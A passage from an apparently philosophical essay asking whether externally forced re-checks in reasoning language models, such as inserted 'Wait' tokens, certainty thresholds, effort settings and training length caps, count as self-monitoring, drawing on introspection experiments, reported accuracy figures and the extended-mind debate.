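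Lindsey measured how often models disowned the word across 50 random pairs of sentence and word. Adding the matching concept before the word made models disown it less often, but adding it afterwards, during the question, did not have a similar effect. The reduction was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in several other models. In Opus 4.1, the intervention worked best slightly past the middle layer. In a related experiment, the model's ability to notice injected concepts peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

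The results suggest but don't prove that the models consulted their earlier activations. The injected pattern may instead have changed how the model understood the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when it worked out the answer afresh. Lindsey checked that models could still copy out the sentence correctly. A crude misreading is therefore unlikely, but the model's associations may still have shifted. He also notes that he used only one or a few prompts per experiment, and that models never encounter such injections in training.

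If his interpretation is right, the experiment suggests that a prompted check can be self-monitoring, which counts against the strict form. The question "Did you mean to say that?" comes from outside, but the answer depends on the model's own state from before the word.

Later work on injected concepts gives some idea of how much a model might notice. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's detection experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was in its trained role as an assistant, so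 they attribute it largely to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Both findings make it hard to predict how a model will respond to an inserted "Wait". A model may detect that something is odd without detecting that someone else wrote the word. Small open models, which most forcing experiments used, may not detect anything. "Wait" is also much less surprising in the middle of a reasoning model's chain of thought than "bread" is after an unrelated sentence.

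No published experiment seems to have asked reasoning models whether they meant to write an inserted "Wait", although the test would be simple. Experimenters could ask about both inserted and sampled words, matched for their probability under the model. At points before the inserted word, they could then amplify the features that Troitskii and colleagues found to promote "wait", and see whether the model more often says it meant to write the word.

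A model that did not treat the inserted word as its own might still evaluate its answer afterwards, just as a person can look again carefully when she knows that someone else told her to. If the model instead took the word as a hint that its answer was wrong, that would be a fault in how it responds to the trigger.

### Every trigger has a history

The strict form also depends on what it means for a system to start something. When a model writes "Wait" without being told to, its parameters and the preceding text determine the word's probability, and a random draw selects it. The parameters came from training on data that people chose, and the text began with someone's question. If a check has to begin without outside causes, no language model has ever started one.

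No language model or person has ever started a check without a prior cause. A student may recheck her sums because a teacher once insisted on it, because her last exam went badly, or because the page looks untidy. Ferrero, in *Action*, takes it as uncontroversial that an action originates in its agent, but only in the sense that the agent has some direct and immediate control over it. That control need not be exclusive or ultimate. If a check had to be uncaused to count as self-monitoring, the standard for checks would be stricter than the one most philosophers apply to actions.

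Defenders of the self-initiation condition can say that a check is self-started if its trigger responds to the system's own state, regardless of where the trigger originally came from. The student may have learned the habit of checking from her teacher, but she checks today because she feels unsure about the third line.

This version of the condition is more plausible, and experimenters can test it. With people, they can keep the cues the same and vary what the person knows, as the tube experiments did with apes. This is harder with a language model, because two runs on the same text produce the same activations. Experimenters therefore have to change the activations directly, or compare texts that differ as little as possible except in whether the work is correct.

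Researchers could give a model two copies of a solution, one containing 17 × 6 = 102 and the other 17 × 6 = 112, and compare the probability of "Wait" a few tokens later. If "Wait" were more likely after the mistake in many such pairs, the trigger for re-checking would be responding to something related to errors. But a planted mistake is usually also an improbable token, so the model might be reacting to surprise, as it might with an inserted word. Researchers could distinguish errors from surprise by testing mistakes that the model itself made with high probability, since those would not be surprising to it.

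The defender gives up the strict form, however, by judging a trigger by what it responds to instead of where it starts. Suppose a program reads the entropy of the model's predictions and inserts "Wait" only when the entropy is high, which is close to what d'Aliberti and Ribeiro recommend. The trigger responds to the model's state, although a program outside the model inserts the word. A model that writes "Wait" after every answer starts the check itself, but not in response to its state. If responsiveness is what matters, only the program's "Wait" meets the condition.

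Self-monitoring may not require a trigger that responds to signs of error either. Pilots run through a checklist before take-off whether or not anything seems wrong, which is partly why the checklist is useful. A pilot who finds that she has set the flaps incorrectly has still caught her own mistake. Although the timing of the check was fixed in advance, its result depended on what she had done.

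## Who controls the length of checking, and where does the system end?

People, programs and models usually share control over how long a model keeps checking its answer. People set limits and penalties, programs enforce them, and the model supplies most of the information about whether the answer is right. If we treat the program as part of the system, some forced re-checks count as self-initiated. Experiments can show what each part does, but they can't determine where to draw the system's boundary.

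### When is one more check worth making?

Suppose a model's current answer is right with probability p, and a check has fix rate a and break rate b. One more check changes the expected accuracy by

(1 − p)a − pb.

If a right answer is worth V and a check uses resources worth C, the check is worth making when V[(1 − p)a − pb] > C. This is the earlier condition for starting a check, written in terms of p. It also determines when to stop if it is applied again after each check.

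In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's mathematics test, the rates for the small Qwen model were a = 0.233 and b = 0.228. If p is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.233 − 0.3 × 0.228 = 0.095, or 9.5 more right answers per hundred. If p is 0.8, it is 0.2 × 0.233 − 0.8 × 0.228 = −0.136, or 13.6 fewer right answers per hundred, so the check wouldn't be worth making even if it took no extra computation.

If the rates stayed the same, each further check would add 1 − a − b, or about 54%, as much as the one before. Starting from p = 0.3, four checks would add 9.5, 5.1, 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points. If a check were worth making only when it added more than four points, the model should stop after two. In practice the rates probably change, since models often become less accurate after many forced continuations.

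The approach comes from *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991), which treats a computation as an action. Its value is the expected improvement in the agent's final action, minus the loss from the delay. An ideal reasoner would lose only time by thinking further, because it could keep its old answer whenever the new one looked worse. A forced re-check can also lose a better answer, because the last answer usually replaces the earlier one whether or not it is better.

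To apply the rule, someone or something has to estimate p for the answer in question, which is the job of monitoring. If half of a model's answers have p = 0.3 and the other half p = 0.8, with the same fix and break rates for both, checking every answer would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but checking only the half with p = 0.3 would raise it by 4.7. Anyone who knew only the overall accuracy of 55% would do best to check nothing, so being able to tell the two halves apart adds 4.7 points.

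### How good does the estimate have to be?

Theron derives a similar rule for a program that flags suspicious steps and then inserts a low confidence rating into the model's working. He calculates what share of the flagged steps must be faulty for the program to help: 36% for Qwen2.5-7B, 45% for Phi-4, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 67% for Mistral-7B. Adding an instruction to re-examine the work whenever the rating fell below 50% lowered the threshold to 21% for Phi-4 and raised it to 81% for Mistral-7B.

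The models' own confidence ratings were almost useless for picking out these faulty steps. The probability that a faulty step got a lower rating than a sound one at the same position, counting ties as half, ranged from 0.500 to 0.561 across the four models, where 0.5 is chance.

Some models distinguished faulty steps from sound ones better in their behaviour than in their ratings. With the added instruction and an inserted rating of 95%, Llama went back over its work in 49% of continuations from faulty steps, and Phi-4 in 17%. No model did so in more than 4.5% of continuations from sound steps. Qwen and Mistral showed little difference between the two. The inserted rating was the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the work itself. The models may have noticed a problem only when a faulty step led to an obvious contradiction a few lines later.

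When Theron inserted a rating of 10% instead, Llama rechecked its work about 92% of the time, whether the step was faulty or sound. The low rating seems to have overridden whatever selectivity the model had. An outside trigger can therefore make a model check more often but less selectively.

### A fixed number of checks, with a better trigger

Budget forcing does not use p, because the experimenters fix the number of checks in advance. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) kept this arrangement but tried to improve the trigger.

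A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ringel and colleagues added a new token to three R1-distill models and initially gave it the embedding of "Wait". They then adjusted only the new token's embedding, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and properly formatted answers. When a model produced the end-of-thinking marker, the program replaced it with the new token, once per problem in training and up to three times in testing.

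| Model and test | Unforced | "Wait" | Request for a critique | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 94.9 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 93.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 35.7 | 41.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent with up to three forced continuations, from Ringel and colleagues. They used a corrected version of GSM8K.*

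The learned token did best on the word problems in GSM8K but helped only the 8B model on AIME 2024. An explicit request, "Critique your previous step and try again", hardly helped. Right after the learned token, the models often started to verify their work or reconsider earlier steps, so the token's embedding seems to have prompted re-checking more effectively than the request in plain English did.

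Part of the apparent benefit came from better formatting. When Ringel and colleagues counted only answers in the required format, the 1.5B model gained nearly 15 points on GSM8K. The gain shrank to 5.6 points when they used another language model to assess badly formatted answers, as in the table.

For the 1.5B model on GSM8K, the learned token turned about 7% of all answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, which implies a fix rate of roughly 32% and a break rate of just under 3%. At those rates, forcing a check would still raise accuracy by about 4 points at p = 0.8, where the earlier rates predicted a large loss. The models and problems differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, but it shows how much the right amount of checking depends on a and b. If checks rarely turn right answers wrong, a program can force them without estimating p.

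### A program that reads the model's certainty

Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a program estimate p from the model's own probabilities. After every 1,000 tokens of working, the program appends the words "Final Answer:" and has the model produce the answer it would give at that point. The certainty of this provisional answer is the lowest probability that the model assigns to any of its tokens,

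c = min P(tᵢ | question, working, earlier answer tokens).

If c reaches a threshold, such as 0.99, the program ends the working and the model gives its answer. Otherwise the model continues without the provisional answer in its text, so the probe doesn't affect what it writes next.

Nogueira and colleagues say the method can prolong reasoning as well as shorten it. But in the algorithm they print, reasoning also ends whenever the model produces the end-of-thinking marker, however low its certainty. The program can stop the model early but can't make it continue. To make the model continue, the program would have to block the marker when certainty was low, which would combine this method with budget forcing.

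They tested the method on AIME 2025 by cutting up saved reasoning traces, so that every threshold was tested on the same reasoning. Over 64 runs, a distilled 14B model solved an average of 14.3 of the 30 problems with the full budget of 32,000 tokens, and 14.0 with a threshold of 0.99. The threshold saved over two million tokens in total, or a little over 1,000 per attempt.

They also scored a version that abstains when certainty is too low, which shows how well certainty tracks correctness. With a threshold of 0.99, the 14B model gave about 14.0 right answers and 14.8 wrong ones per run and abstained on the rest, so only about 49% of the answers it gave were right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave about 21.4 right answers and 4.1 wrong ones, or 84% right. The threshold filtered out nearly half of the wrong answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but only about one in sixteen from the 14B model.

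This isn't surprising, because the probe measures how strongly the model's reasoning points to an answer. A model that has reasoned its way to a mistake will give the mistaken answer a high probability. Average certainty kept rising after accuracy levelled off, and Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens mostly reinforced a conclusion the model had already reached. A program that treated certainty as p would stop checking many of the answers that most needed checking.

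### Effort settings and model-chosen thinking

Many developers let users choose an effort level, such as low or high, which influences how much a model reasons. The user chooses the level before seeing the answer, so the setting gives the model no information about whether it has made a mistake. But the user is often the best judge of V and C, since she may be the only one who knows what a right answer is worth to her and how long she can wait. It therefore seems sensible to leave V and C to the user and p to the model. The checking is still the model's own, just as a student who decides what to recheck in the last ten minutes of an exam is monitoring herself even though the examiners set the time.

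The model has to be trained to respond to such a setting. Zavidnyi and colleagues told the original Qwen3.5-4B, at the start of its reasoning, that it had a budget of 4,000 tokens. Its average length on AIME fell only from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens, and was also 23,400 with a stated budget of 16,000, so the model evidently didn't plan around the limit. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) cites similar difficulties with instructions to skip the reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned anyway, while models trained on worked examples followed the instructions.

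Developers have also begun to leave more of the decision to the model. Zhu and Li list several 2025 models that can answer with or without extended working, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, introduced a mode called adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic, the model decides in this mode when deeper reasoning would help. Developers who build on the model can still set an effort level that makes it more or less selective.

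Such a description covers who is supposed to decide, but not how well the decision matches the need for more thinking. Zhu and Li mention a measure of how often a model starts extended reasoning on real users' questions. A model could score well on this measure by thinking rarely, even if it picked the wrong questions. A better test would have the model answer every question both with and without extended reasoning, then check whether the reasoning helps more on the questions where the model would have chosen to use it.

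### How a training limit becomes a habit of stopping

A model's own decision to stop may reflect the conditions of its training more than the state of its answer. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with a cap on the length of each attempt. An attempt that reached the cap without an answer received no reward, just as a wrong answer did. Training with a cap of 4,000 tokens raised the share of AIME problems that Qwen3.5-4B solved within that limit by 34.8 percentage points.

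After the training, Zavidnyi and colleagues raised the limit to 64,000 tokens, but the model hardly used the extra space. It wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, down from 27,300 before training, and scored 30.2 points below the original model. In effect, it had learned to work as if the cap were still there. The same pattern appeared in two other small models, and when the training used varied logic and reasoning puzzles instead of mathematics.

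Further experiments suggest that cutting attempts off causes this. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B left 79% of its attempts unfinished on the usual training problems but only 24% on GSM8K. After training on the usual problems, its AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens was 22.3 points below the original model's, compared with 6.8 points below after training on GSM8K. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made the model answer at the cap and rewarded correct answers, the loss almost disappeared, but so did the gain on short attempts.

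They then trained the model by imitation on two sets of its own correct solutions, each solution using at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The model had finished by itself in one set, while in the other the researchers had cut its reasoning short and asked for an answer. With up to 64,000 tokens available, the original model solved 78.8% of the AIME problems. Training on the naturally short solutions raised this to 83.0%, and training on the shortened ones lowered it to 40.4%. The sets probably also differed in difficulty, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to that alone.

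If the capped model had only learned to stop early, adding "Wait" should have restored some of the lost accuracy. On AIME, it restored none. Zavidnyi and colleagues infer that training had compressed the reasoning itself, so that a model made to continue no longer reasoned in the way that had made long attempts useful. That fits the result, but the test was weak because up to four insertions of "Wait" raised the average to only about 8,000 tokens, far below the original model's 27,300. The experiment shows that a few thousand extra tokens don't help, but it doesn't show whether 20,000 would.

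Shortening the model's working sometimes lowered its score only slightly. A version trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens used 4,560 tokens on GPQA-Diamond instead of 11,150 and scored 2.2 points lower. On LiveCodeBench, it used 8,310 instead of 38,320 and scored 1.0 point lower. By the rule for one more check, stopping earlier on those tests could well be right if tokens are expensive. But the cap also shortened the model's working on AIME, where the extra tokens had raised the score far more, so the model hadn't learned to judge when further thought would help.

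Li and colleagues treated the point where a model stops thinking as a sign that it has deliberated enough. For a model trained under a tight length cap, that point may mostly reflect the cap. The model does stop itself, since it produces the end-of-thinking marker, but a habit of stopping at about the same length would require no monitoring.

### Is the program part of the system?

Whether a forced re-check starts outside the system depends on whether we count the system as the model alone, the model and its decoding program, or the model, the program and the user. The decoding program selects every token, including each "Wait" that we would normally call self-started. If the system is the model alone, then no re-check starts entirely inside it.

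Philosophers have debated a similar question about people and their tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as biological memory does for the other visitor, so its contents should count among his beliefs.

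Clark and Chalmers give four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. It is a constant in his life, its information is easily available to him, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. They aren't sure the last one is necessary.

Ordinary token selection meets the first three conditions fairly well, if we adapt them from stored beliefs to processes. It is always present when the model writes, its result is immediately available, and the model continues from whatever token it gets. The routine that inserts "Wait" meets them less well. Developers can add or remove it between runs, and the model can't call on it when it needs a check, the way Otto can open his notebook. The model usually continues from the inserted word without objection, but Lindsey's experiments suggest that some models can disown words they didn't choose.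 The model also never accepted the routine on an earlier occasion.

A user who occasionally asks "Are you sure?" is further from meeting the conditions, because she may not be there or think to ask. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind could extend to another, but they have in mind people who rely on each other as much as Otto relies on his notebook.

The main objection is that being connected to a thinking system doesn't make something part of it. Adams and Aizawa made this objection in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), and later called the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. A teacher may watch a pupil's face and say "look again" whenever the pupil seems unsure. The two affect each other constantly, but we would still say the teacher is monitoring the pupil. By the same reasoning, a program doesn't become part of a model just by reading its probabilities and inserting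 words.

The objection is persuasive against using connection alone as the test. It is less decisive here because Clark and Chalmers ask for more than connection, and because self-monitoring doesn't require every part of the system to think, just as a person can evaluate an answer though no single neuron does. The parts do have to form a single system for the purpose at hand, and whether they do depends partly on our interests. Someone choosing a product to rely on should assess the model together with the program that comes with it, while someone who wants to know what the model learned in training should leave the program out.

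Whichever boundary we choose, we have to apply it consistently. If we count the program as part of the system when crediting the system with good answers, we also have to count it when asking who started the check. If we count the user too, every check becomes self-started, and the strict form of the self-initiation condition excludes nothing. The table avoids the problem by naming the part responsible for each step.

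| Case | Starts | Evaluates | Revises | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of "Wait"s | Program | Model | Model | Program overrules the model up to the fixed number, then model |
| Learned continuation token | Program | Model | Model | As above |
| Certainty-guided reasoning | Program, every 1,000 tokens | Model supplies probabilities, program applies a threshold | Model, if it continues | Program or model, whichever is first |
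| Effort setting | Model, influenced by the user | Model | Model | Model, influenced by the user |
| Model-chosen thinking | Model | Model | Model | Model, within any limit |
| Model trained under a tight cap | Model | Model | Model | Model, early out of habit |
| "Wait" added when the model is uncertain | Program, using the model's probabilities | Model and program before the word, model after it | Model | Model |

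*"Model" under "Evaluates" means that any evaluation happens there, not that the model is known to evaluate.*

### Checks triggered by the model's own uncertainty

The last row, where a program inserts "Wait" when the model's entropy is high, is the hardest to classify. The entropy comes from the model, but the program compares it with a threshold and acts on the result. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring and control form a complete loop, half of which runs through ordinary software.

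Suppose engineers trained the model to write "Wait" in exactly the cases where the program would have inserted it. The text would be the same, but most people would now say that the model responds to its own uncertainty. It seems odd that a process should become self-monitoring just because one comparison moved from the program into the model's parameters.

The opposite comparison is just as awkward. Nogueira and colleagues note that a second model could do the probing in certainty-guided reasoning. If that model read the first model's reasoning, assessed the answer independently and decided when the reasoning should stop, it would look much more like a supervisor. Yet the surrounding program could stay the same, and the first model would receive the same interventions.

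One difference is that the model in the entropy case can use the measurement only through the word it gets, and "Wait" doesn't convey how uncertain the model was or about what. A person with diabetes who wears a glucose sensor also gets an alarm based on a measurement of her body, but she can see the reading, knows what it means and can change the alarm settings. We readily call that self-monitoring. If the sensor reported only to a nurse, who then phoned and told her to eat something, we would be more inclined to say that the nurse was monitoring her.

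A program could give the model more of this information by writing the measured uncertainty into the model's working, as Theron did with invented ratings. But the model might not weigh that number against the work, since Llama acted on low ratings about equally often whether the work was faulty or sound.

Entropy may also be a poor guide to errors. It can be high because there are several good ways to phrase the next sentence, and it can be low when the model is confidently wrong. To test whether the combined system responds to its own state, experimenters could have the program trigger checks from real entropy values in one condition and from values shuffled among answers to the same problem in another, with the same number of checks in each. If the real values gave better results, the timing of the checks would carry useful information about the particular attempt.

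Nobody seems to have run that comparison. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found larger gains among uncertain answers, but they gave the reconsideration cue to every answer and sorted the answers by entropy afterwards. Giving the cue only to the most uncertain fifth would have avoided four fifths of the second passes, but it would have raised overall accuracy in mathematics by only about 3 points, compared with about 8 when every answer received it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much computation a check takes.

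If the entropy trigger proved informative, the model and program together would count as self-monitoring on any account that requires only that evaluation guide what the system does next. The case for saying that the model alone monitors itself would be weaker, because it supplies the signal but doesn't determine the response, and on Frankfurt's account of guidance, the program that stands ready to intervene does part of the guiding. Any evaluation the model carries out after "Wait" appears can still be its own self-monitoring, even if the larger system initiates it.
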